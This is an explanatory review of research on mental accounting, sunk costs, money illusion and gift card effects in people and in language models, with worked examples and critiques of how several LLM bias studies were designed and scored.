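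The models thus ignored the old purchase price of the wine but relied on that of the books, although the same principle applies to both. The wine question lists the current value as one of its answers, while the bookshop question gives two costs and two prices that are easy to subtract. The models may also have misread the bookshop question. Joe has the better deal only if the two men sell at the same time. If a model assumed that Joe's sale was also a year after Tom's, his $45 would be worth about $41 in Tom's money, and Tom would be the right answer.

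### Questions about money and questions about feelings

Ciganovic and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reasoned in real terms when a question was objective, and answered more like people when it was subjective. The clearest evidence comes from a story about two graduates who both start on $30,000. Ann gets a 2% rise after a year without inflation. Barbara gets 5% after a year with 4% inflation, so her real pay rises by only about 1%.

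| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is doing better in economic terms | 98% | 71% |
| Ann is happier | 47% | 36% |
| Ann is more likely to leave for another job | 18% | 65% |

The models almost always answered correctly that Ann was better off, but about half of their answers named Barbara as the happier one. As with Mr A and Mr B, the answers about happiness are predictions about other people, so they don't show that the models have the illusion themselves.

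The division into objective and subjective doesn't fit other questions well. Whether Ann or Barbara will leave is also a question about people, but the models leaned the opposite way from the human respondents. The paper's conclusion still lists that result as human-like. The bookshop question is plainly economic, and the models mostly gave the human answer.

Wording also changed an economic decision. In one scenario, a manager in Singapore must agree now on how to price computers for delivery in two years, either at a fixed $1,200 or at the market price at delivery. The market price is safer in real terms because the firm's costs also rise with inflation. When the description stressed real profit, the models chose the market price in all 60 answers. When it stressed the number of dollars, which makes the fixed price look safe, they chose the market price only 60% of the time, almost the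 same as the 59% of people who did. Much of the models' resistance to money illusion may therefore depend on the prompt mentioning inflation in the right place.

Some of the answers named money illusion or cited the 1997 study, so recall probably explains part of the good performance.

Ciganovic and colleagues used the free chat websites with default settings, which also gave the models' makers some influence on the test. Chat services can add their own instructions to a user's question and change them without notice, so another team may not be able to repeat the experiment exactly. The websites also don't show the scores behind an answer, which would reveal whether a model was nearly undecided between Tom and Joe. The published percentages pool all six models, so they don't show a reader which model to trust with a purchase. The 46 answers in favour of Tom could have come mostly from four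 models that always chose him, or from all six choosing him about three times in four.

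## Lost tickets and sunk costs

Someone who buys a theatre ticket can be said to open a mental account for the play and enter the price as a cost. The evening's enjoyment goes into the same account and closes it. Tversky and Kahneman's theatre problem tests what happens when the ticket is lost before the play. In their results, 88% of people said they would buy a ticket after losing a $10 bill, but only 46% said they would buy another after losing a $10 ticket. In the lost-ticket version, the seat was not marked and the ticket can't be recovered, so respondents can't expect to get in without buying another.

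Let W be the person's money at the start, before they have lost or bought anything.

| | Lost the bill | Lost the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket now | sees the play, has W − $20 | sees the play, has W − $20 |
| Goes home | no play, has W − $10 | no play, has W − $10 |

The two columns are identical. Whatever a person thinks of the play, they should make the same choice in both cases.

Suppose someone values the play at $15 and, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, adds the cost of the second ticket to the cost of the first. After losing the bill, they compare $15 with $10 and buy a ticket, but after losing the ticket, they compare $15 with $20 and go home. Their mistake is to count the first ticket as a cost of seeing the play but not as a cost of going home. If they counted it in both cases, they would compare a $5 loss from seeing the play with a $10 loss from going home, and buy.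 Loss aversion can't change this, because a $5 loss is better than a $10 loss however strongly someone dislikes losses. The account seems to work as a spending limit, and only the lost ticket counts towards it.

### Costs that make people carry on

A past cost can also have the opposite effect. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent money on it. In Thaler's 1980 example, a family has paid $40 for tickets to a basketball game 60 miles away, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. They go, but admit that they would have stayed at home if the tickets had been free. Staying at home would mean closing the account at a $40 loss, which people dislike.

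Thaler explained this with the value function. Because the curve for losses flattens, the unpleasant drive hurts less on top of the $40 loss than it does by itself. Suppose the drive is as bad as losing $20 and the game is worth $17. With an exponent of 0.88, and λ set to 1 to leave out loss aversion, the game has a value of 12.1. The drive by itself has a value of −14.0, so a family with free tickets stays home, which is the correct choice. After a $40 loss, the drive lowers the total value by only 11.0, so the family that paid goes to the game.

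The same calculation gives the wrong answer for the theatre. Spending $10 on a ticket hurts by 7.6 on its own but by only 6.4 after a $10 loss, so people who have lost a ticket should be more willing to buy one than people who have lost a $10 bill. One likely reason they aren't is that a second ticket leaves the first wasted, whereas driving through the snow puts the $40 to use.

The lost ticket and the sunk cost both break the rule that unrecoverable costs shouldn't matter, but the lost ticket makes people spend less and the sunk cost makes them spend more. A person or a model could easily show one effect without the other, so the two don't measure the same thing.

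### The ticket as a manager's investment

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) included a version of the theatre problem in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which tested 20 models for 30 biases. Each model took 1,000 tests per bias, or 30,000 in total. Each test consists of two nearly identical prompts. GPT-4o wrote 200 management scenarios and filled in the details of the prompts. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found flaws in three. The models could reason freely before choosing an option.

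In the mental accounting test, the model plays a manager who has decided on an investment. In the first prompt the company has lost the investment irrevocably, and the manager can make another one like it. In the second the company has lost the same amount in some unrelated way, and the manager decides whether to go ahead with the original investment. The model answers on a seven-point scale. If a₁ and a₂ are its two answers, the score in its usual form is

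m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that the typical human bias gives a positive score. Suppose option 1 means very unlikely to invest and option 7 very likely. People's reluctance after losing the ticket would make a₁ the smaller number, so k is −1. A model that answers 2 after losing the investment and 6 after the unrelated loss scores −(2 − 6)/6, or 0.67.

The averages for the 20 models were as follows.

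| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | GPT-4o |
| 0.62 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 0.56 | Gemma 2 27B |
| 0.36 | Yi-Large |
| 0.34 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| 0.05 to 0.14 | Mistral Small, Mistral Large, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-4o mini, WizardLM-2 8x22B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemma 2 9B |
| −0.04 to 0.04 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| −0.12 | WizardLM-2 7B |
| −0.38 | Llama 3.2 1B |

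GPT-4o's score of 0.74 was unusually high. Fifteen of the 20 models scored 0.14 or less, and a model that answered at random scored 0.01. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest score, but this means little because it failed to choose an option in a third of all its tests. All the models date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

The formula also makes scores hard to interpret. It divides by the larger answer, so a one-step move scores 0.50 from 1 to 2 but only 0.14 from 6 to 7. The maximum score on a seven-point scale is 6/7, or 0.86. GPT-4o could have reached 0.74 by reversing its decision from 1 (flat refusal) to 7 (complete enthusiasm) in most of the tests, or by moving only from 1 to the undecided midpoint of 4 in nearly all of them.

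### What a failed investment tells the manager

A bigger problem is that a lost investment may provide a lot of information about whether the next one will succeed, while a lost theatre ticket provides none about whether the play is good.

In one scenario, a marketing manager is launching a telephone company's new service package on social media. Suppose a $100,000 campaign brings in $250,000 if it works and nothing if it fails. The manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the product suits social media. A campaign works 80% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance of success is therefore 50%, and the expected return of $125,000 justifies the cost.

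If the first campaign fails, the probability that the product suits social media falls from 50% to 20% by Bayes' rule. The chance that a second campaign works is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, and its expected return is $80,000, so the manager should refuse. If the company had instead lost $100,000 in a warehouse flood, the expected return would still be $125,000, and the manager should go ahead. A model with no mental accounts could reason this way, answer 1 and then 7, and get the highest possible score for mental accounting.

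How much of GPT-4o's score this explains depends on how the company lost the money. If a thief intercepted the payment before the campaign ran, the loss would be as uninformative as the lost ticket. But the published description describes the investment only as "lost irrevocably", which could mean a theft or a failed campaign. The two prompts also pose slightly different questions. The first is about making a new investment to compensate for the lost one, which sounds like chasing losses, and the second is about keeping to an existing plan. A cautious model could answer them differently for that reason alone.

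A later result fits the explanation that models treat the loss as evidence. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave samples of the same tests to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. On the mental accounting items, the answers to the two prompts matched 33.4% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to consider only "the objective facts and expected outcomes", the share fell to 16.8%. That instruction should weaken a bias but strengthen an inference from a failed project to the next one. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have interfered with valid heuristics. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because they added the instruction to only one of the two prompts, so any shift it caused up or down the answer scale would also have reduced the matches.

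Huang and colleagues also write that Malberg's team found that models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. That seems to be a mistake, because none of the team's 30 tests varies how much money has already been spent. The closest test, on escalation of commitment, describes a decision that has turned out badly and varies whether the model or someone else made it. The models stuck with their own decisions only slightly more, with an average score of 0.07.

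### Separating recall from disposition

The theatre problem and sunk cost stories are famous, so a model that gives the human answer to them may only be recalling the published result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic experiments in a form designed to distinguish such recall from the model's own tendencies.

Each experiment has a named version, in which the prompt states what is being studied, and a disguised version, which presents the same task as routine work. Both were run with the canonical textbook content and with new, invented content that has the same structure. Bose tested these four combinations with no persona, an agreeable persona and a disagreeable persona, which makes 12 conditions. In the sunk cost experiment, each condition had 160 responses, all from gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

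An effect should shrink with new content if it depends on remembering the textbook story, and vanish in the disguised version if it depends on knowing what the experimenter is looking for. Only an effect that persists through both changes looks like a standing disposition. However, Bose can't check that the invented stories are unlike everything in the training data, and a model might apply the general pattern of a remembered experiment to new content.

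In the sunk cost stories, respondents decided whether to continue a project with poor prospects. The stories appeared with or without a sentence about money already invested. The effect is the share of responses in favour of continuing when that sentence is present, minus the share when it is absent. Bose puts the human figure at about 35 percentage points, a rough summary of a varied literature.

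| Content and version | Agreeable persona | No persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical, disguised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Canonical, named | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| New, disguised | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| New, named | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.9 |

The largest of these differences, in percentage points, amounts to three responses out of 160. Nothing in the design produced a sunk cost effect.

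This result is clear for these prompts, but it is probably weaker evidence about the model. The stories state that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. If the model abandoned it nearly every time without the extra sentence, that sentence could produce an effect in the human direction only by overturning an easy decision. The zeros suggest that the model did abandon it nearly every time. If its choices had varied more at a temperature of 0.7, chance would usually have produced at least a small difference between the two sets of responses, and nine exact zeros out of 12 would be very unlikely. As with GPT-3.5's trips for the discounted calculator, an influence too weak to change an easy answer could still matter when the choice is close.

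The other four experiments show why the extra versions are worth the trouble.

In the conformity experiment, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer to a simple question about the lengths of lines. gpt-oss-120B never followed them in the disguised version. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed them 83% of the time with the textbook lines and 39% with invented strings of symbols. In some of these responses it stated the correct answer, then gave the group's answer anyway. Two Llama models rarely conformed in either version. But with the agreeable persona and the experiment named, the larger one conformed 46% of the time with the lines and only 4% with the symbols, as one would expect if it had memorised the original.

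**Anchoring** is the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. It had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of known facts, but when the quantity was invented, the estimates almost equalled the number in the prompt. Naming the experiment made little difference. Bose points out that using the only number available may be reasonable.

People tend to choose a sure outcome over a gamble when the outcomes are described as gains, and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. The model showed this framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The difference was then 62 percentage points in the textbook story about a disease and 79 in an invented story. Recalling the textbook figures can't explain the larger effect in the invented story, but recalling how such experiments turn out might. The disagreeable persona reversed the effect.

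To test whether it favoured its own group, the model had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. It declined in up to 24% of cases without a persona and at most 4% with one. The calculation of favouritism excludes these refusals, so differences between conditions may partly reflect which responses remain.

Apart from conformity, these findings come from a single model, with one story or type of content in each version. Naming the experiment was enough to make gpt-oss-120B imitate human participants in two other cases, but not in the sunk cost experiment. Perhaps "sunk cost" usually appears in training text next to advice to ignore it, so a model that recognises the experiment gives the textbook answer instead of the human one. Testing this guess would require models trained on different text.

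Other tests of this kind also found a small effect. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) examined eight biases and found that sunk cost was one of two with minimal impact. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro in which the sunk cost effect was weak or negligible in eight models.

### Agents that keep searching

Results differ when models act over several steps instead of answering questions about a story. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that use search tools. The researchers counted how often each model switched to another strategy after seeing a record of earlier failed searches, and how often it did so after seeing a record of neutral documents irrelevant to the answer. Eight of nine models switched significantly less often after the failed searches. The drop was largest for a Qwen model,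 where it was already substantial after two failed searches. For the other seven, it was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points.

The textbook response to a sunk cost is to ignore the past, but here the past was informative. A run of dead ends is a reason to switch more often, so switching less is a worse error than it first appears. However, it may not be the same error that people make. The models had no money or effort of their own at stake, because the researchers had written the record. Language models also tend to continue patterns in the text they are given, so a record that repeats one strategy could by itself make that strategy more likely. The neutral record controls for the effect of having a history to read, but perhaps not for this tendency to continue patterns.

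*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models on a task other researchers had developed to study why people persist with goals they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models ranged from one extreme to the other. A model's answer to a sunk cost story is therefore poor evidence of whether it will drop a failing plan as an agent. That behavior matters more than the answer to someone who lets an agent spend money or computing time.

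### Comparing the two effects directly

There is only thin evidence that models treat a lost ticket differently from lost cash but ignore sunk costs. It comes mainly from two tests, and no model is known to have taken both. One tested GPT-4o and a few other models from 2024, which could have given the same answers by treating a failure as evidence. The other tested gpt-oss-120B with a prompt that made the right answer obvious. Some models may still show this pattern. The two effects have different causes in people, and a model might have learned both a habit of budgeting by category and the rule about sunk costs, which is better known and easier to state.

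A direct comparison would give the same models the same sums and the same kind of decision. Suppose a company can pay $10,000 for a stand at a trade fair, which will bring in a known profit before the cost of the stand. There could be three versions:

- A thief has stolen $10,000 from the company, and it has not yet paid for a stand.
- The company has paid $10,000 for a stand, but the organiser has lost the booking and won't refund it. The same stand is available for another $10,000.
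- The company has paid a $10,000 deposit that it can't get back, and must pay another $10,000 to use the stand.

In each version $10,000 is gone, and another $10,000 buys the same stand. None of the losses is evidence of how well the fair will go, which removes the difficulty with the manager's investment. Varying the profit from, say, $6,000 to $14,000 would show the point at which a model starts to accept. If the model treats money as fungible, that point is $10,000 in every version. A model that treats the lost booking as people treat the lost ticket would require more than $10,000 in the second version, and one with a sunk cost effect would accept less than $10,000 in the third. An amount of money for each version is easier to interpret than a ratio of two options on a scale, and if the range of profits is wide enough, it avoids results limited by a floor of 0% or a ceiling of 100%.

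The experimenters would also need Bose's named and disguised versions, and several stories instead of one. New stories make a model less likely to recall the original problem, but they can change the problem's logic, as turning a ticket into an investment did. Testing the new stories on people first would show whether the human effects still appear.

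## Gift cards, windfalls and the source of money

The most direct test of fungibility changes only where the money comes from. Suppose two people each have $500 and see the same products at the same prices. One has all of it in a bank account, while the other has $450 in a bank account and $50 on a gift card. Someone who treats money as fungible would buy the same things in either case.

A comparison of gift cards and cash can easily change more than the source of the money. A person with $500 in the bank and a $50 gift card is richer than a person with only the $500, and may buy a nicer dinner for that reason alone. The card also has to be as useful as cash. If it works in only one shop, a dollar left on it is worth less than a dollar in the bank, and a rational shopper will spend it more readily.

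*The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending* (Dan, 2025) describes an experiment that avoids both problems. Students received a tuition refund from their university, and the experimenters called it a "bonus" to some and a "rebate" to others. The amount and source were the same, but the students who heard "bonus" spent more of the money.

### Gift cards and unhappy money

In *Gift Cards and Mental Accounting*, Helion and Gilovich (2014) asked people to imagine having a gift card and some cash, and needing to buy both a treat and something practical. People tended to use the card for the treat. A repeat of the study linked this to beliefs about how people should use different kinds of money. In *The psychology of gift-giving and receiving* (2014), Helion explained that using a gift card for textbooks or paper towels "feels like a misuse of the card".

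This is labelling, but it doesn't violate fungibility, because the person buys the same two things either way and has the same amount left. Helion and Gilovich's next experiment is a better test. Participants had to spend part of their pay in a laboratory store, and those who got that pay as a gift card spent more of it on treats. Helion and Gilovich also looked at sales in a campus bookstore, where treats made up a larger share of gift card purchases than of credit card purchases. That pattern could again come from students who buy the same things as ever and just choose which card to use for each.

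Reinholtz, Bartels and Parker (2015) found in six studies that gift cards for a particular retailer shift people's choices towards that retailer's typical products. Gift cards may therefore not favour treats in particular. A sports shop's card would favour running shoes over sunglasses, even if the sunglasses were the greater indulgence.

Payment methods also seem to affect how much people spend in total. *How you spend affects how much you spend* (2008) reports four studies in which people spent less with cash than with credit or gift certificates. *Managing Mental Accounts* has stronger evidence from outside the laboratory. People who received an unrequested credit card at an effectively random time bought things with it without cutting back on their other cards, so their total spending rose for a while. The extra credit does not seem to explain this, because spending rose even among the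 people least short of ready money, and debts did not rise to match.

How people spend money depends on the feelings attached to it as well as its source. Levav and McGraw (2009), in *Emotional Accounting*, gave 648 students vignettes about a windfall that arrived in happy or unhappy circumstances. In one, a gift from an uncle coincided with either his visit or his illness. When the students could spend the money on a treat, such as a stereo, 44% declined if the circumstances were unhappy and 27% if they were happy. General sadness doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a follow-up, 66% declined the stereo when the uncle who had sent the money was ill, but only 44% did when the sick person was a family friend unconnected to the gift.

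An uncle's illness might bring expenses, which would be a good reason to save. Two experiments with real money avoid this problem. In the first, 81 students unexpectedly received $2 for filling in a survey and had to spend it on a coupon for a textbook or ice cream. Of those told that a computer company had funded the survey, 22% chose the textbook coupon, compared with 44% of those told that a cigarette company had. In the second, 98 students had $1 to spend on a pen or a chocolate bar. When the money came from a search engine company, 27% chose the pen, compared with 51% when it came from a tobacco company.

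Levav and McGraw call this "laundering", because a practical purchase seems to clean the money. In one of their vignette studies, 54% of students with unhappy money reported bad feelings about it when asked before choosing what to buy, compared with 27% of those asked afterwards. An inheritance and a birthday present are both windfalls, but people can feel differently about them, so it is wrong to say that people simply waste windfalls.

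Dan pooled 36 studies of people who received unexpected or unearned money and then spent it or took risks with it. In studies that measured amounts, the average effect was modest: the windfall raised spending or risk-taking by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.51 in questionnaires, 0.43 in laboratories and 0.17 in field experiments, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. It also fell from 0.64 in studies before 2009 to 0.18 in those after 2020. Dan required a comparison group that had received little or no benefit, so part of the effect may come from having more money rather than from the money's source. The human benchmark for language models is therefore less solid than the gift card studies alone suggest.

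### Choosing a fishing reel with a birthday card

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) included the source of money in an experiment on 12 language models. Seven were open models (three sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 3). The other five were DeepSeek v4 Pro, GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.7 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM 5.2.

In each trial, a shopper describes a standard and a premium version of a product and asks which to choose. The model must answer A or B. One pair is a graphite fishing reel for $29.99 and an aluminium one for $69.99. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five options, without brand names, for each of 100 products, and GPT 5.4 scored their quality from 0 to 100. Pairing neighbouring options gives four pairs per product, and presenting each pair in both orders gives 800 questions in total.

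The shopper either says only that they need the product or adds one of five kinds of cue. Consumer researchers associate one version of each cue with buying for pleasure and the other with buying for practical reasons.

| Cue | Pleasure version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | curious, considering an upgrade | replacing a worn-out one without overpaying |
| Shop | specialist page with staff picks | comparison page sorted by price |
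| Payment | gift card | checking account |
| Justification | a treat after a demanding project | an ordinary, practical purchase |
| Way of thinking | how the product would improve the experience | how to complete the purchase |

The template allowed payment by gift card or credit. In the printed example, the shopper is "paying with a gift card I received as a birthday present" or with money from "my regular checking account". Both versions include a sentence saying that the shopper keeps any unspent amount. Without that sentence, a model might treat the leftover balance as expiring, which would be a good reason to buy the more expensive product.

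All 12 models chose the premium product more often with the pleasure cues than with the practical ones, on average more than twice as often. The payment cue had the smallest effect of the five, with the gift card raising the rate of premium choices by 36% relative to the checking account. The treat raised it by 248% relative to the ordinary purchase.

These are relative increases, so the change in percentage points depends on the starting rate. A 36% rise could take the rate from 50% to 68%, or from 10% to 13.6%. A 248% rise multiplies the rate by 3.48, so if the figure compares average rates, the models chose the premium product at most 29% of the time for an ordinary purchase. In general, practical cues moved the rate 2.8 times as far from the no-cue rate as pleasure cues did, so the models leaned towards premium products unless a shopper sounded thrifty.

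Sun and colleagues call the payment effect small next to the substantial changes that similar cues produce in people, but the human results don't clearly support this. In Levav and McGraw's experiment with $2, 56% of people chose ice cream when the money came from the cigarette company and 78% when it came from the computer company, a relative rise of 39%. For the chocolate bar, the rise was 49%. Those experiments compared happy with unhappy money, not a gift card with a bank account, but the 36% payment effect is roughly similar in size.

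The payment cue is also an imperfect test of fungibility. It leaves out the card's balance and the shopper's total wealth, and a shopper with a birthday gift card may be richer. Most gift cards also work only in certain shops, so a shopper might value a dollar left on the card at 80 cents in cash. Suppose this shopper would pay $35 more for the aluminium reel than for the graphite one. The $40 price difference costs them only $32 if they pay by card, so they should buy the aluminium reel with the card and the graphite one from the bank account. Some of the 36% may come from this kind of reasoning, which doesn't involve a mental account.

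### More premium choices, or different weights?

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether the models reach human-like choices in a human-like way. They based their account of how people choose on a theory by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Giacomo Lanzani and Shleifer, in which a shopper first categorizes a purchase by comparing the situation with past ones. A jar of jam looks like a luxury in a farm shop and a staple in a convenience store. The shopper then focuses on quality if the purchase seems like a luxury and on price if it seems like a staple.

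If q is a product's quality and p its price, its value to the shopper is

u = α_Q·q − α_P·p,

where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. The shopper buys the premium product if its extra quality, multiplied by α_Q, exceeds its extra price, multiplied by α_P.

Suppose the graphite reel scores 55 for quality, the aluminium reel scores 73 and costs $40 more, and α_P = 1. If α_Q is 2, the extra quality is worth 36, so the shopper buys the graphite reel. If paying by gift card raises α_Q to 2.5, the extra quality is worth 45, so they buy the aluminium one. But the card could instead leave both weights unchanged and add a fixed bonus of 10 to anything labelled premium. The aluminium reel's advantage would then be worth 46 and the shopper would still buy it, so we can't tell from a single choice whether the card changed the weight on quality or added a bonus.

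To tell them apart, one has to vary the price and the quality. Sun and colleagues multiplied the premium price by ten factors between one and two, and separately rewrote the premium description at five levels of quality. Together with the original questions, this makes about 140,000 trials per model. They then fitted this regression, once for price and once for quality:

ℓ = β_H·H + β_R·log r + β_HR·H·log r + controls.

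Here ℓ is the gap between the model's scores for the premium and standard answers. H is 1 for a pleasure cue and 0 for a practical one. In the price regression, r is the factor that multiplies the premium price, and in the quality regression it is the ratio of the two quality scores. The regressions control for the product pair, the type of cue and the order of the options.

β_H measures how far the cue pushes the model towards the premium product in general, like the fixed bonus. β_HR measures whether the cue changes the model's sensitivity to price or quality. For example, if β_R is −2 for price and β_HR is 0.5, doubling the premium price lowers ℓ by 1.39 with a checking account but by only 1.04 with a gift card. The theory predicts a positive β_HR in both regressions, since a pleasure cue should make people care less about price and more about quality.

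GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash do not reveal their scores, so this analysis covers ten models and five cues, or 50 combinations.

| Effect of the pleasure cue | Share of combinations | Share if each direction were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price, more sensitive to quality | 26% | 25% |
| As predicted for price or quality, but not both | 62% | 50% |
| More sensitive to price, less sensitive to quality | 12% | 25% |

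The predicted pattern appeared about as often as it would by chance. The type of shop produced it in six of the ten models, and the reason for shopping produced it in none. The other three cues, including payment, produced it seven times in total across the ten models.

The models responded systematically to price and quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price made them 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely. Sun and colleagues estimated these sensitivities precisely, so the changes in them seem real, though they don't seem to follow a common rule. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, became more sensitive to both price and quality when the shopper focused on the experience of using the product, and less sensitive to both when the shopper was considering an upgrade.

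However, the criterion is stricter than it needs to be. The ratio α_Q/α_P determines how much a shopper will pay for quality. If a cue raises α_Q from 2 to 3 and α_P from 1 to 1.2, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5 and the shopper will pay more for quality, as a person would. But the cue counts as a failure because the shopper also becomes more sensitive to price. A cue that only made a model more decisive would also raise both sensitivities. The ratio moved in the human direction in the 26% of combinations that met the criterion and in the opposite direction in another 12%. In the remaining 62%, it could have moved in either direction.

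The models did behave as if they sorted purchases into categories. Sun and colleagues placed eight unanswered shopping questions before a question that had no cue. The Gemma and Qwen 3 models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight had practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight had pleasure cues. Cues also mattered most for products that fall between the clearly practical, like dish soap, and those clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints.

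### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

In the theory, people are sensitive to context partly because their attention is limited. If models had the same limitation, larger ones and those that reason before answering should be less sensitive to it.

Model size had no consistent effect. Among the four Qwen 3 models, the two largest reacted less to the cues than the two smallest. Among the three Gemma 3 models, larger size went with a stronger reaction, and the 27-billion-parameter version reacted about three times as strongly as the 4-billion one. The commercial frontier models in the sample, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reacted more on average than Qwen 3 32B, but they also reasoned before answering, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

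The four Qwen 3 models allow a fairer comparison, since each can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Reasoning did not make any of them less sensitive to the cues, and it made the 8B and 14B versions significantly more sensitive. It produced human-like weights in all four models for one cue, the shopper's way of thinking, which is close to an explicit instruction about what to pay attention to. Its effects on the weights for the other cues were inconsistent.

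So a little more computation probably wouldn't correct the payment effect, because a model that reasons at length can find more reasons to spend a birthday gift card on something nice.

### What shared choices leave open

A person and a language model may both choose a better reel when they have a gift card, but still respond differently to a change in price. Suppose a shop expects many customers with gift cards after Christmas and is considering raising the price of its premium reels. If gift cards make people less sensitive to price, the increase will lose few sales. A language model would correctly predict that more customers will choose the premium reel, but its answers about the price increase could mislead the shop, because the gift card may make the model more sensitive to price.

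Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. This is plausible, but they did not put their questions to people. They compared the models' answers with a theory and with earlier studies of people, which used other products and wording. Shoppers given the same pairs and cues might also have shown the predicted weights for only some cues. The tasks also differed, since people in the gift card studies were spending their own money or imagining that they were, while the models were advising someone else.

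### A windfall in a simulated town

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, September 2026) describes a simulation in which 100 language-model agents had their own money. They lived in a copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, where they worked shifts, ran businesses and bought things from priced menus while the software tracked every rupee. In nine runs of two simulated weeks, with Qwen3.8-27B making the decisions, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 Nepalese rupees (NPR) after the first day, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth.

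At the end of the two weeks, the agents given the grant still had 96.7% of it, so they had spent 3.3%. Purchase records give a similar estimate. Agents with the grant spent NPR 2,096 on average and the others spent NPR 1,896, a difference of NPR 200, or 4.0% of the grant. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Regmi and colleagues compare them with human households, which typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

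The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the agents had 13 days to spend the grant, whereas well-known estimates for people, such as those for the 2001 US tax rebates, cover about three months. At the same rate, the agents would have spent roughly 23% to 28% of the grant in three months, which is within the human range. This extrapolation is unreliable because the measured effect is so close to zero, but the difference in time is too large to ignore. The agents may also have had little to splurge on, since the economic actions the paper names are buying food, setting prices, starting a shift and paying another agent.

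The experiment measures saving, not labelling, because the 20 agents differed from the other 80 both in where some of their money came from and in how much they had received. A test of fungibility would need a third group that earned an extra NPR 5,000 in wages on the same day, as a one-off payment. If that group also spent 4%, the agents would be very thrifty but would treat wages and gifts alike. If it spent 30%, they would be labelling money, but by saving more of a gift than of wages, the opposite of people who spend windfalls freely.

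A language model that hoards a windfall when it plays a resident of Lakeside may still be able to predict that a real family will spend part of its rebate. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to predict the survey answers of real US households, and some of the tasks concerned spending after the 2001 rebates and the 2008 stimulus payments. Those tasks belong to a group about policies and shocks, which also covers events such as job loss. On the group's numerical questions, Claude Fable 5.1 had 13.6% less error than a baseline forecast that households would not react at all, and Claude Opus 5 had 9.5% less.

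### When the label says something about the user

The shopper with the gift card asks the model, "Which option should I choose?" The model is advising someone who may well keep mental accounts, not spending its own money. If this shopper would feel that dish soap was a waste of a birthday present, recommending something nicer could be good advice. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer a user's beliefs and preferences from the context, and that this could explain why the frontier models in their sample reacted most.

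Even a weak clue can change a recommendation. Suppose that 40% of shoppers would be happier with the premium reel, and that 15% of these mention a gift card, compared with 10% of the rest. Among shoppers who mention one, the share who would be happier with the premium reel is

0.4 × 0.15 / (0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10) = 50%.

An adviser who was leaning towards the cheaper reel should now be undecided, and any further hint would decide the recommendation. Such an adviser would also react most to cues when the decision was already close, which is the pattern Sun and colleagues found. Their results on ambiguous purchases therefore fit this explanation as well as they fit the theory of categories. The same is true of the eight earlier questions, because a shopper who has just asked about eight treats probably likes treats.

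*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally work out a user's unstated preferences through conversation, although success varied a lot with the task. That doesn't establish that they were doing so with the gift card.

The effect sizes give mixed support. A shopper who talks about deserving a treat has almost stated a preference, and that cue had the largest effect. The payment source, which reveals much less about what the shopper wants, had the smallest. But the cue about the shopper's way of thinking is also close to an instruction, and it had only a moderate effect.

 

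These grounds do not excuse every response to a label. What a user wants may not be in their interest, and an assistant that always steers gift card money towards premium goods will cost some people money they would rather have kept. The shopper also said that any unspent amount remained theirs, which hints that they cared about it. The excuse is weaker still when a model buys supplies for a company, since the company wants the best value whether the money comes from a grant or from sales. Keeping to a limit that a user has set is part of an assistant's job, but nobody had set one here.

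Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a study of how sellers' claims influence AI shoppers. A phrase such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may contain information, so a model that reacts to it isn't necessarily irrational. But saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product gives the same information as saying that one in ten returns it, so a model that responds differently to the two is reacting to the wording. Applying this distinction to gift cards requires a prompt in which the source of the money reveals nothing about the user.

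### A test that separates the two explanations

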